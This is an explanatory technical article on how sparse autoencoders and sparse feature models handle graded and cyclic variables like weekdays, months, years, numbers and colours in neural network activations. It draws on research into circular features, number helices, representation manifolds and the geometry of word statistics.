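# Continuous and cyclic variables in sparse feature models of neural networks

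## What the sparse model of features assumes

A neural network computes in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token of a text (a word or a piece of one) or every patch of an image. Sparse feature models reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large set, called the dictionary, in the hope that each vector stands for one thing a person could name, such as Arabic script or a dog's snout. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and by what internal steps. They use dictionary vectors rather than single neurons, which would be simpler, because many neurons have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and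 Korean text.

Dates, numbers, positions and colours are hard for these methods to handle. Each is a *variable*, a quantity in the world or the text that takes values. A variable's *presence* is whether an input involves it, and its *value* is which of its possible values it takes when present. For example, the weekday is present in a sentence about last Tuesday, with the value Tuesday, but absent from a sentence about cheese. A dictionary may spread one variable over many of its units. The cause might be the variable itself, the network's way of representing it, or the method, and telling these apart requires knowing what the method assumes.

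### A sum of a few directions

For an activation x, the model is

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + noise

Here b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a fixed direction (a vector of length one), and each zᵢ is a number that gives how strongly direction i contributes. There are usually more directions than x has entries. For any one input, nearly all of the zᵢ are exactly zero.

The sparse model of features comes from work on natural images. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated an image as a sum of basis functions and conjectured that each image needs only a few functions from a large set. They trained 192 functions on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. The training cost added the squared error of the reconstructed patch to a penalty that grew as activity spread over more coefficients.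 Their equation has no noise term; the squared error allows for noise instead. The learned functions were small oriented edges at different places and scales, similar to the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. When Olshausen and Field generated images from known sparse components, the algorithm recovered those components.

The coefficients in that work were continuous numbers with a distribution peaked around zero. Olshausen and Field also interpreted the penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior over the coefficients, assuming that the coefficients are statistically independent. Edge orientation in the data was a cyclic variable, since an edge turned through 180 degrees has the same orientation as before. The trained set covered orientation with many separate functions, each tuned to its own angle. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete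 basis set*, then studied the case of more functions than input dimensions, which is the usual one in work on networks.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, applied the same picture to the inside of a neural network. A *feature* is a property that the network represents. They call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the network represents several features at once by adding their directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. They generated artificial data so that the features would be known. Each feature is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They assumed that features are sparse, that there are more features than neurons, and that some features matter more to the task than others. They call the uniform distribution arbitrary and add that an exponential or power-law distribution would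 also be natural.

### Superposition

A layer with 512 neurons has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model could use far more features than that. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces allow this because the number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with the dimension. However, it causes interference, in which an active feature makes every feature with an overlapping direction look slightly active as well. Sparsity reduces interference because rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step that sets small readings to zero can remove much of the rest. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues had a small network compress five features into two numbers. When all five features were always present, the network stored only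 the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) notes that work with sparse dictionaries assumes real networks have more linear features than dimensions.

### The sparse autoencoder

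If activations do have this form, someone still has to find the directions. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network with an encoder that estimates the strengths and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one unit of the dictionary, a *latent*, and the matching column of D is that latent's fixed direction. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

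‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the squared error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind, with between 512 and 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

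Ideally, training would limit the L0 count, the number of nonzero latents. That count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to train against, so the L1 sum of the latents' strengths is used instead. An SAE could make this sum as small as it liked by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, but *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that holding the directions to length one prevents this. Even then, the L1 penalty pushes strengths below their true values. For a single latent with exactly the right direction and true strength a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2. This shrinkage matters little for a feature that is only present or absent, but it distorts a feature whose strength carries information.

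Gao and colleagues use TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero, so squared error is the only loss the method needs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes two other variants. BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest values over a batch of b inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) still starts from the same encoder, TopK rule and unit-length directions for a vision model.

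The papers often use "feature" for both latents and features, which obscures the question of how closely the two correspond. There is evidence that SAEs work when the assumptions hold. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge report that an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered almost exactly the artificial features from which they had built their data. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they do rely on a comparison of SAEs trained on two transformers that differed only in random seed. The latents of one had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest counterparts in the other, against 0.46 for neurons. This shows that the latents are reproducible, but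 a consistent bias in the method could also produce that result. A low loss is even weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every point in activation space, and would have no structure.

### Strength along a fixed direction

In this model, a feature is either absent or present at any strength in a range, so the common shorthand "on or off" is partly wrong. Statisticians call such a quantity a *spike-and-slab* variable because it has a spike of probability at exactly zero and a slab of probability spread over other values. The artificial features in *Toy Models of Superposition* are spike-and-slab variables. With sparsity S at 0.99, a feature is absent from 99% of inputs, and in the rest its strength may be 0.03 or 0.97. TopK also lets the strength of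 a present feature vary, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) cites TopK's separation of sparsity from the size of the strengths as its advantage.

The sparse model assumes that each latent adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so changing the latent's strength changes the length of its contribution but not its direction. A single latent can therefore represent a variable whose value is an amount, but not one whose value appears as a change of direction. The model also assumes that most features are absent from most inputs.

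### Four kinds of misfit

A variable can fit these assumptions poorly because it is graded, is cyclic, needs several dimensions, or always has a value. People tend to confuse these properties, partly because colour has all four. The date "Tuesday 17 March 1987" in a text and the colour of a teal door in a photograph both involve such variables.

| Variable | Graded | Cyclic | Numbers needed | Absent from most inputs |
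|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday in a text | No, seven separate values | Yes | Two, to keep the cycle | Yes |
| Year in a text | Yes | No | One, if it runs along a straight line | Yes |
| Colour of an image patch | Yes | In its hue | Three | No |

The year is a graded variable, with 1987 close to 1986 and far from 1912. The sparse model can still handle it if the network stores the year as a length along one direction, with 0 for 1900 and 1 for 2000. One latent then represents 1987 with a strength of 0.87. However, 1900 has strength zero, the same as a text with no year in it, so the latent can't distinguish the two unless the scale starts above zero. An L1 penalty is also about seven times as large for 1987 as for 1912, though nothing about the years justifies the difference. Strength can also be interpreted differently. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron fires more strongly the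 better an input matches its template, and on that reading 0.5 would be a doubtful sign of a year rather than 1950. The model fails entirely only if the network represents years along a curve, so that different years point in different directions.

Cycles are harder. Put the weekdays on a line with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, and two neighbours end up furthest apart. For seven separate days this is a nuisance, since each still has its own number. For a continuous cycle such as the time of day it is worse, because any continuous rule that gives one number to each point of a circle must give the same number to some pair of opposite points. Some hour would be indistinguishable from the hour twelve hours later. A faithful code needs two numbers. (The circle itself is one-dimensional, since a single angle fixes a point on it. Its *ambient dimension*, the number of linear directions needed to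 contain it, is two.)

A concept that takes several numbers to describe, such as the colour teal, can still fit the sparse model. A forum post, *One dimensional vs multi dimensional features*, contrasts storing a colour as three amounts along fixed red, green and blue directions with storing it as a point on a continuous surface of colours. The first method satisfies the sparse model but uses up to three latents for one colour. A date also takes several numbers, but it splits into weekday, day, month and year, which appear separately in phrases like "on Tuesday" or "in 1987".

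The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, as Olshausen and Field's reading of the penalty assumes. They are present or absent together, and because their squares add to one, knowing one determines the other up to its sign. Bricken and colleagues remark that the early toy experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* considered features correlated in whether they were active, but not in their values when active.

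Whether a variable always has a value depends on the data as well as the variable. Most tokens have nothing to do with weekdays, so the sparse model suits the presence of a weekday well. The word "teal" is also rare in text, but every patch of a photograph has some colour. In the toy model, the network did not superpose features that were always present. It gave the most important ones a dimension each and ignored the others. An SAE needs active latents on nearly every input to represent such a variable, because the offset b can absorb only its average. Under TopK, these latents take up some of the k active latents allowed per input.

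### Two codes for Tuesday

There are at least two ways to encode the weekday. A *one-hot* code has seven latents, one for each day, and represents Tuesday by setting the second latent to 1 and the others to 0. A two-number code assigns the days angles a seventh of a turn apart and records the cosine and sine of each angle. If Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday is at about 51 degrees, and its code is (0.62, 0.78). Both codes identify the day exactly, and both also show whether any day is present. In the one-hot code, a latent is active only when a day is present. In the two-number code, the vector has length 1 for every day and 0 when no day is present.

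In an SAE the two-number code needs four latents, because strengths cannot be negative and each axis has a positive and a negative half. That is three fewer than seven. But each input then costs more. The one-hot code has one active latent and an L1 sum of 1 on every day. The two-number code has two active latents on every day except Monday, and its L1 sum averages about 1.27 over the week. An SAE with latents to spare therefore does better with seven. (Under block sparsity, which limits how many groups of directions are active and leaves the values inside a group free, the plane could count as one unit and this advantage would go.)

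The circular and one-hot codes also have tradeoffs outside the training loss. A one-hot code, which gives the seven days perpendicular directions, would use seven dimensions, while the circle uses two. But the days are harder to tell apart on the circle. A readout tuned to Tuesday gives 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, where the one-hot readout gives 1 and 0. With 31 days of the month, the neighbours would read 0.98, and a little noise would hide the difference. The circle also can't distinguish "Tuesday or Thursday" from a faint Wednesday, because half of Tuesday plus half of Thursday points in exactly the direction of Wednesday, at reduced length. The one-hot code can distinguish them, but it doesn't represent the order of the days, since every pair is equally far apart, and it has no place for a value between two days.

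That last difference depends on perpendicular directions, which the sparse model does not require. If the seven one-hot directions lie at equal angles in a single plane, the one-hot code produces exactly the same seven activations as the cosine and sine. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. These activations fit the model with seven features, one per day. They also fit it with two features, cosine and sine, except that those two are not sparse or independent. They do not fit it with a single weekday feature that has one direction. The SAE's objective favors the seven latents over the cosine and sine because they give a lower loss per input, whichever description is closer to how the network uses the plane.

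## How dates, numbers and colours are laid out in activation space

The seven weekdays can form a circle in a network's activations whether the network has a separate feature for each day or represents the day as a position on the circle, so a picture of the activations can't show which one it uses. Better evidence comes from changing an activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes to match. Engels, Michaud and colleagues did this for weekdays and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which began this line of work. Before that, researchers had found circles mostly in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, such as working out that five days after Saturday is Thursday.

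### Features that need a plane

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers for each input on which the feature is active. A list of two numbers might only be two ordinary features side by side, so they call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of place names might be. Or the feature may be a mixture, in which b is 0 for a share of the points and nonzero for the rest, as with a one-hot code for dog breed.

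A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated, and no straight line contains more than two of its points. The weekdays are a harder case if they are exactly seven points on a circle. A line through two of those points contains two sevenths of the probability, so on a strict reading of the definition the weekdays would be a mixture, and therefore reducible.

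In practice, two graded scores replace the definition of an irreducible feature. The separability index is the mutual information between a and b (how much one reveals about the other) at the rotation that makes it smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues also restate superposition to include such features. In their version, an activation is still a sum of many sparse features, but each feature has its own small subspace, and these subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another.

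To find such features without naming them in advance, they used SAEs. They expected an SAE to cover the plane of a circle with many latents in neighbouring directions, because the sparsity penalty favours this over a cosine and sine pair. They therefore grouped latents by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each group, they removed all other latents from the reconstruction and plotted what remained along its *principal components*, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most.

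"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports circular features in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and Mistral 7B, a larger open model. In both models, the weekdays and the months each lie in order around a circle, as do the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks intensity, which sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

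Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the weekday, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by the product of the two scores. The month group fell to 105th when the scores were combined another way. Engels and colleagues had already picked out these three groups by eye, so the ranking shows that the scores roughly match their judgement, but it is weak evidence of how common such features are. They found few other groups they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their search missed them.

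### Changing the day

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. Both had only trivial accuracy when the same sums were written as plain modular arithmetic with numbers. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model computes with it.

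Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation at the weekday's token. They kept its top five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle with the days at equal angles. To turn Monday into Thursday, they set the position on that circle to Thursday's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. They then compared the model's *logits*, its raw scores for possible next tokens, for the old and new answers.

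In the early layers of both models, this intervention had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about Thursday, and usually more than swapping in all five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. Because the rest of the activation held only averages, the result shows that the plane is enough to represent the day. It doesn't rule out that the model normally also uses other information about the day.

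Researchers moved the activation at Mistral's layer 5 to points inside and outside the circle formed by the days of the week, at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to 2. The model's top answer varied with the angle. A single circular feature would produce this result, but so would seven separate directions in the same plane, with each answer ranking first in the sector around its direction. Mistral does place "very early on Monday" towards Sunday, but researchers dispute whether this makes the circle continuous.

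Engels and colleagues compared two planes for weekdays in Mistral, one built from SAE latents and one fitted to labelled prompts. At layer 8, the SAE's plane worked slightly less well, with an average logit difference of −2.01 against −2.58 (lower is better). But when they reused both planes at layer 6, the fitted plane stopped working, at 0.03, while the SAE's plane still gave −2.32. The group of latents had captured something that persists across layers, even though no single latent in it represented the weekday.

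### Strength as length, value as angle

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, discussed these results in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024), whose notes are meant to be read like remarks at a lab meeting. He argued that earlier writing on linear representations, including his own team's, had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thinks the second claim matters far more, and it allows multidimensional features.

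On this account, linearity means that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity scales its vector. For a hue feature, doubling the intensity doubles the vector without changing the hue, so each hue has its own ray from the origin, and changing the hue at constant intensity moves the vector at right angles to its ray. If the intensity falls to zero, the circle of hues shrinks to a point, which a constant offset may move away from zero. The cone in GPT-2 and the two-number weekday code both have this form.

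A model could represent years along a line that misses the origin. If one coordinate is 1 whenever a year is present and another runs from 0 to 1 over the century, each year has its own angle. If the model instead stored years as lengths along one direction, a weakly represented 1987 would be identical to a strongly represented 1912.

On this view, a circular feature is like an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, one per ray, with no ray more basic than the others. This leaves open when to call it one feature and when to call it a set of separate features that occur together. Olah suggests that continuity would be evidence for a single feature with many values, for example if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

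Olah also suspected that a network might bend such a shape through more dimensions than seem necessary, to keep neighbouring values apart. On a plain circle of twelve months, neighbours have a cosine similarity of cos 30°, or 0.87. If the network adds a second circle of equal size that goes round twice a year, the similarity falls to (cos 30° + cos 60°)/2, or 0.68. The months still form a single closed loop in the same order, but the loop now spans four dimensions. Olah therefore warned that even when the first two components show a tidy circle, the rest are not necessarily noise, since they may separate the neighbours.

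### The number helix

Circles also appear in models' representations of whole numbers, even though whole numbers don't repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums a + b with a and b between 0 and 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums correctly.

They first ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves of different periods, to the activations after the first layer. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. Over the numbers from 0 to 99, the first principal component rose almost in a straight line. It jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J stores three-digit numbers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the waves in one formula:

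helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

C is a matrix that they fitted by linear regression. The formula has one straight term and a circle for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line with a single circle would trace an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase, and they call the version with four circles a generalized helix. (The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so that circle is only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.)

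The circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers, and the circle with period 100 separates numbers that are far apart. For example, 27 and 28 are 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. 27 and 37 coincide on every circle except the one with period 100, where they are 36 degrees apart.

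Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. They included 100 partly because people count in base 10, and the wave with period 2 shows up clearly when they analyse 360 numbers but not 361. They therefore call the Fourier analysis preliminary and rely on *activation patching*. They ran the model on one sum, such as 27 + 5, and on another with a different first number. In the second run they replaced the activation at the first number's token with helix(27) and measured how much the logit for 32 rose. They also inserted the real activation, its first nine principal components, a version of the helix with the circles but no line, and a polynomial with nine terms for comparison. The table gives the average rise at each method's best layer in GPT-J.

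| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

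For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation, while principal components with the same number of dimensions recover 73%. Most of the helix's effect comes from its circles, since dropping the line reduces it only slightly. The helix also recovers more of the effect than the principal components on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no effect. Removing the helix's subspace from the activation does about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

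The helix performs worse than the principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix for addition and may have further structure for other tasks. They also fitted a circle with period 100 to all the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13 and so on up to 93 onto it. Each landed roughly in its correct place, with 93 between 89 and 95. They take this as evidence that the numbers lie on a *manifold*, a smooth low-dimensional shape that activations trace as a variable changes value.

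Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add numbers by rotation, like turning a clock hand. In GPT-J, a few attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) copy the helices that represent a and b to the last token. Later layers combine them into a helix for a + b, then convert that into an answer. The trigonometric identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b would allow this combination. The nine-term helix for a + b reproduces the last token's activations well, at some layers better than 27 principal components. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that applies the identity, and the fit is weaker in Llama.

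An experiment on precision suggests why a model might use circles rather than a line. A straight line fits the number activations in GPT-J with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along that line gave the right answer for less than 20% of the sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Small errors along a line turn one number into its neighbour, and the circles with short periods help prevent this. Consistent with this explanation, when GPT-J answered with a wrong number, it was off by exactly ten in over 70% of cases, and numbers ten apart have the same position on three of the four circles.

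### Distance along the curve

The shapes found so far come from particular models and tasks, but Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, set out a general theory of how a variable's values correspond to points on such a shape. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For years, the distance is the number of years between them, and for hues it is the shorter way round the colour wheel. As in Olah's account, each feature present in an input contributes a strength multiplied by a unit vector, whose direction depends on the feature's value.

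Their theory rests on two assumptions:

- Values and directions correspond one to one, and nearby values have nearby directions.
- For nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions depends only on the distance between them, and falls smoothly as the square of that distance grows.

If the set of values is closed and bounded, the one-to-one correspondence is enough to determine the overall shape of the representation. A range of years becomes an unbroken curve that never crosses itself, a cycle of hues becomes a loop, and seven separate weekdays become seven separate points.

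The assumption about similarity then fixes lengths. Let two values be a small distance d apart, with directions u and v, and let g be the function that turns squared distance into cosine similarity. For vectors of length one,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) = 2 − 2g(d²)

Identical values have similarity 1, so g(0) = 1, and for small d the function is close to 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative. Substituting this gives

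‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

A long path along the manifold is made of many such small steps, each stretched by the same factor, so its length is that factor times the length of the matching path through the values. On a plain circle with distance measured in radians, the factor is 1. When the months lie on two circles at once, the similarity between points an angle d apart is (cos d + cos 2d)/2, which gives a factor of about 1.58 everywhere on the loop.

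Cosine similarity indicates distance only between close neighbours. Two values on opposite sides of a twisted loop may have a higher cosine similarity than two that are closer in the cycle, so the distance between far-apart values has to be measured along the curve.

Modell and colleagues tested this on three variables. For names of colours and dates of the year, they used vectors from an OpenAI model that turns a text into one vector. For years of the twentieth century, they used the GPT-2 latents that Engels and colleagues had found. To measure distance along a manifold, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links on the shortest route between two points. The hues formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and the years lay along a curve in almost perfect order. For dates, distance along the curve matched distance in the calendar well (correlation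 0.97), while they called the match for colours weakly plausible.

Years initially failed the test because recent years were further apart along the curve than early ones. Modell and colleagues then measured time on a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. This scale makes the gap between 1989 and 1999 over four times the gap between 1900 and 1910, and it raised the correlation to 0.99.

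This success is weaker evidence than it seems from the number, because the researchers chose the scale after the calendar had failed to fit. Any smooth curve matches a scale read off the curve itself, so the theory is tested only when the distance comes from another source. It passes that test for dates. In the text embeddings, distances matched a simple scale only when the researchers kept just the first few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure of their own.

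They also suggest a reason for the bends. Each layer of a network begins by taking linear combinations of its input. If years lay on a simple arc, a linear step could read off the year but little else. If the curve bends through more dimensions, the same kind of step can also read off other functions of the year, such as its square. This is a working hypothesis about what is useful to a network, and their tests don't address it.

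### From word counts to waves

A simpler explanation begins with the text that models learn from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, an older kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If P(i) is the frequency of word i and P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur together, their association is

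M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

The matrix M has an entry for each pair of words, which is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Training makes the dot product of the two word vectors approximate this entry. In the simplest case, each coordinate of the word vectors, listed across all words, is an eigenvector of M (a vector that M only stretches) multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue (the factor by which M stretches it).

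The central assumption is that the association between two months depends only on the gap between them. January and March are then as closely associated as June and August. Write c₀ for the association of a month with itself, c₁ for neighbouring months, and so on up to c₆ for months half a year apart. The rows of M for January and February, with the columns running from January to December, are

January: c₀ c₁ c₂ c₃ c₄ c₅ c₆ c₅ c₄ c₃ c₂ c₁

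February: c₁ c₀ c₁ c₂ c₃ c₄ c₅ c₆ c₅ c₄ c₃ c₂

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix of this kind is *circulant*, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see this, number the months m = 0 to 11 and take the wave cos(30°·k·m), which completes k cycles a year. Multiplying M by this wave gives, for month m, a sum over all twelve months. The months g steps before and after m have the same coefficient, and together they contribute

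c_g [cos(30°k(m + g)) + cos(30°k(m − g))] = 2c_g cos(30°kg) · cos(30°km)

Every term in the sum therefore contains the original wave cos(30°km), and the rest adds up to a number that doesn't depend on the month:

λₖ = c₀ + 2c₁cos(30°k) + 2c₂cos(60°k) + 2c₃cos(90°k) + 2c₄cos(120°k) + 2c₅cos(150°k) + c₆cos(180°k)

The matrix only scales the cosine wave by λₖ, so the wave is an eigenvector. By the same steps, the sine wave is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ. Each frequency therefore gives two equally strong components, a cosine and a sine, and plotting one against the other puts the twelve months on a circle.

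To see which circle dominates, suppose the association halves with each month of separation, so that c₀ = 1, c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 0.25 and so on. The wave with k = 0 is the same for every month, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The others are as follows.

| Cycles per year (k) | Eigenvalue λₖ | Components | Share of remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 22% |
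| 3 | 0.61 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 2 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% |

The first two principal components are the once-a-year cosine and sine, so a two-dimensional plot shows the calendar as a circle. A third component adds a wave that completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle. Waves like this form the extra circles that pull neighbouring months apart, and they appear here without assuming that a network needs to tell months apart.

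The symmetry alone guarantees waves but not a circle in calendar order. If months half a year apart were strongly associated and all other pairs were not, the leading waves would repeat every six months, and January and July would share the same position. The circle also requires the association to weaken as months get further apart. Karkada and colleagues found that it does in English Wikipedia, roughly exponentially. A month's association with itself does not fit this pattern, but it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and so leaves their order unchanged.

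Years have a beginning and an end, so their matrix isn't circulant. If its entries decay exponentially with the distance between years, the components are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete whole cycles. The leading component runs roughly from the earliest years to the latest, and the next separates the middle of the range from its ends. Plotted together, these two form an open horseshoe, and further components add ripples to it. A linear probe can still recover the year from a weighted sum of the components, and its error shrinks as it uses more of them. A linear probe's success in reading years from a model is therefore not evidence that the years lie along a line.

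This account conflicts with the work of Modell and colleagues in two ways. First, if the association between years depends only on the gap between them, neighbouring years should be equally far apart everywhere on the curve, but in GPT-2 the recent years are spaced farther apart. In real text, association depends on the gap alone only approximately, and the Wikipedia embeddings have visible kinks at the two world wars. Second, an exact exponential decay falls too sharply at small gaps for the smooth similarity that Modell and colleagues assume, and the full curve would be infinitely rough. But its first few waves are smooth, which may be why distances in the text embeddings matched a simple scale only in the first few components.

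### A circle without the months

Karkada and colleagues tested their account with an intervention on the statistics. They set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if the months occurred near each other only by chance, and rebuilt the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left May out when finding the components, because the word has another common meaning.)

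The order of the months can be recovered from how often they occur near other words, because many of those words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs near "December" more often than near "August". Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In a model of this effect, each word is most frequent at one time of year and less frequent further from it. Averaged over the year, the association between any two words then depends only on the gap between their peak times, which produces the symmetry. The eigenvalues also grow with the number of seasonal words, so erasing the 144 entries for the months barely changes the leading waves.

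The circle of months reflects the time of year, a variable that affects much of the vocabulary and not just the twelve month names. A network may not treat the time of year as a single continuous feature, though, since correlations between separate month features can also produce a circle.

The theory has gaps even for word embeddings. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia text about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues think this is why their predictions usually get the absolute size of the waves wrong, although the frequencies and relative sizes are right. They also fitted the rate of decay to the data.

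For large language models, the evidence is a match between predicted and observed shapes, which falls short of a proof. Activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, showed the predicted circle for months and open curve for years. Unlike a fixed embedding, though, a language model can revise a word's vector in context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word "May" alone, the word's activation stayed off the circle in every layer. When "May" followed "The month of the year is", its activation moved towards its place between April and June over successive layers.

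## Why a sparsity penalty divides one variable among many latents

An SAE has to represent the circle of months with latents that each have one fixed direction, whatever produces the circle. To see what the training loss favours, suppose the activation can be any point on a circle of radius 1. The SAE has n latents whose directions are equally spaced around the circle, and their strengths can't be negative.

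### A circle in n pieces

Let δ = 2π/n be the angle between neighbouring directions. A point x that lies an angle t past direction d₁, and so δ − t short of direction d₂, is exactly

x = [sin(δ − t)/sin δ]·d₁ + [sin t/sin δ]·d₂

The two strengths add up to cos(t − δ/2)/cos(δ/2). This sum is 1 when the point lies on one of the directions, and it is largest halfway between them. Averaged over the circle, it is

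mean L1 = (n/π)·tan(π/n)

No other exact code has a lower sum. Strengths that add up to 1 can only reach points in the polygon that has the n directions as its corners. Between corners, the circle lies outside this polygon, so the total strength must be at least the factor by which the polygon has to be enlarged to reach the point. More corners bring the polygon closer to the circle, so the total needed is closer to 1.

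Now suppose that only one latent may be active. The best choice is the nearest one, at some angle t, with strength cos t. It leaves a squared error of sin² t. Since t runs from −π/n to π/n, the average is

mean squared error = 1/2 − (n/4π)·sin(2π/n)

| Latents on the circle | Mean L1 sum, exact, two latents active | Mean squared error, one latent active |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
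| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

For large n, the error and the excess of the L1 sum over 1 are both close to π²/(3n²), so doubling the number of latents cuts both by about three quarters. The L1 penalty therefore always favours more latents, though the gain soon becomes tiny. Going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the sum by 0.22, and going from 24 to 48 lowers it by 0.004.

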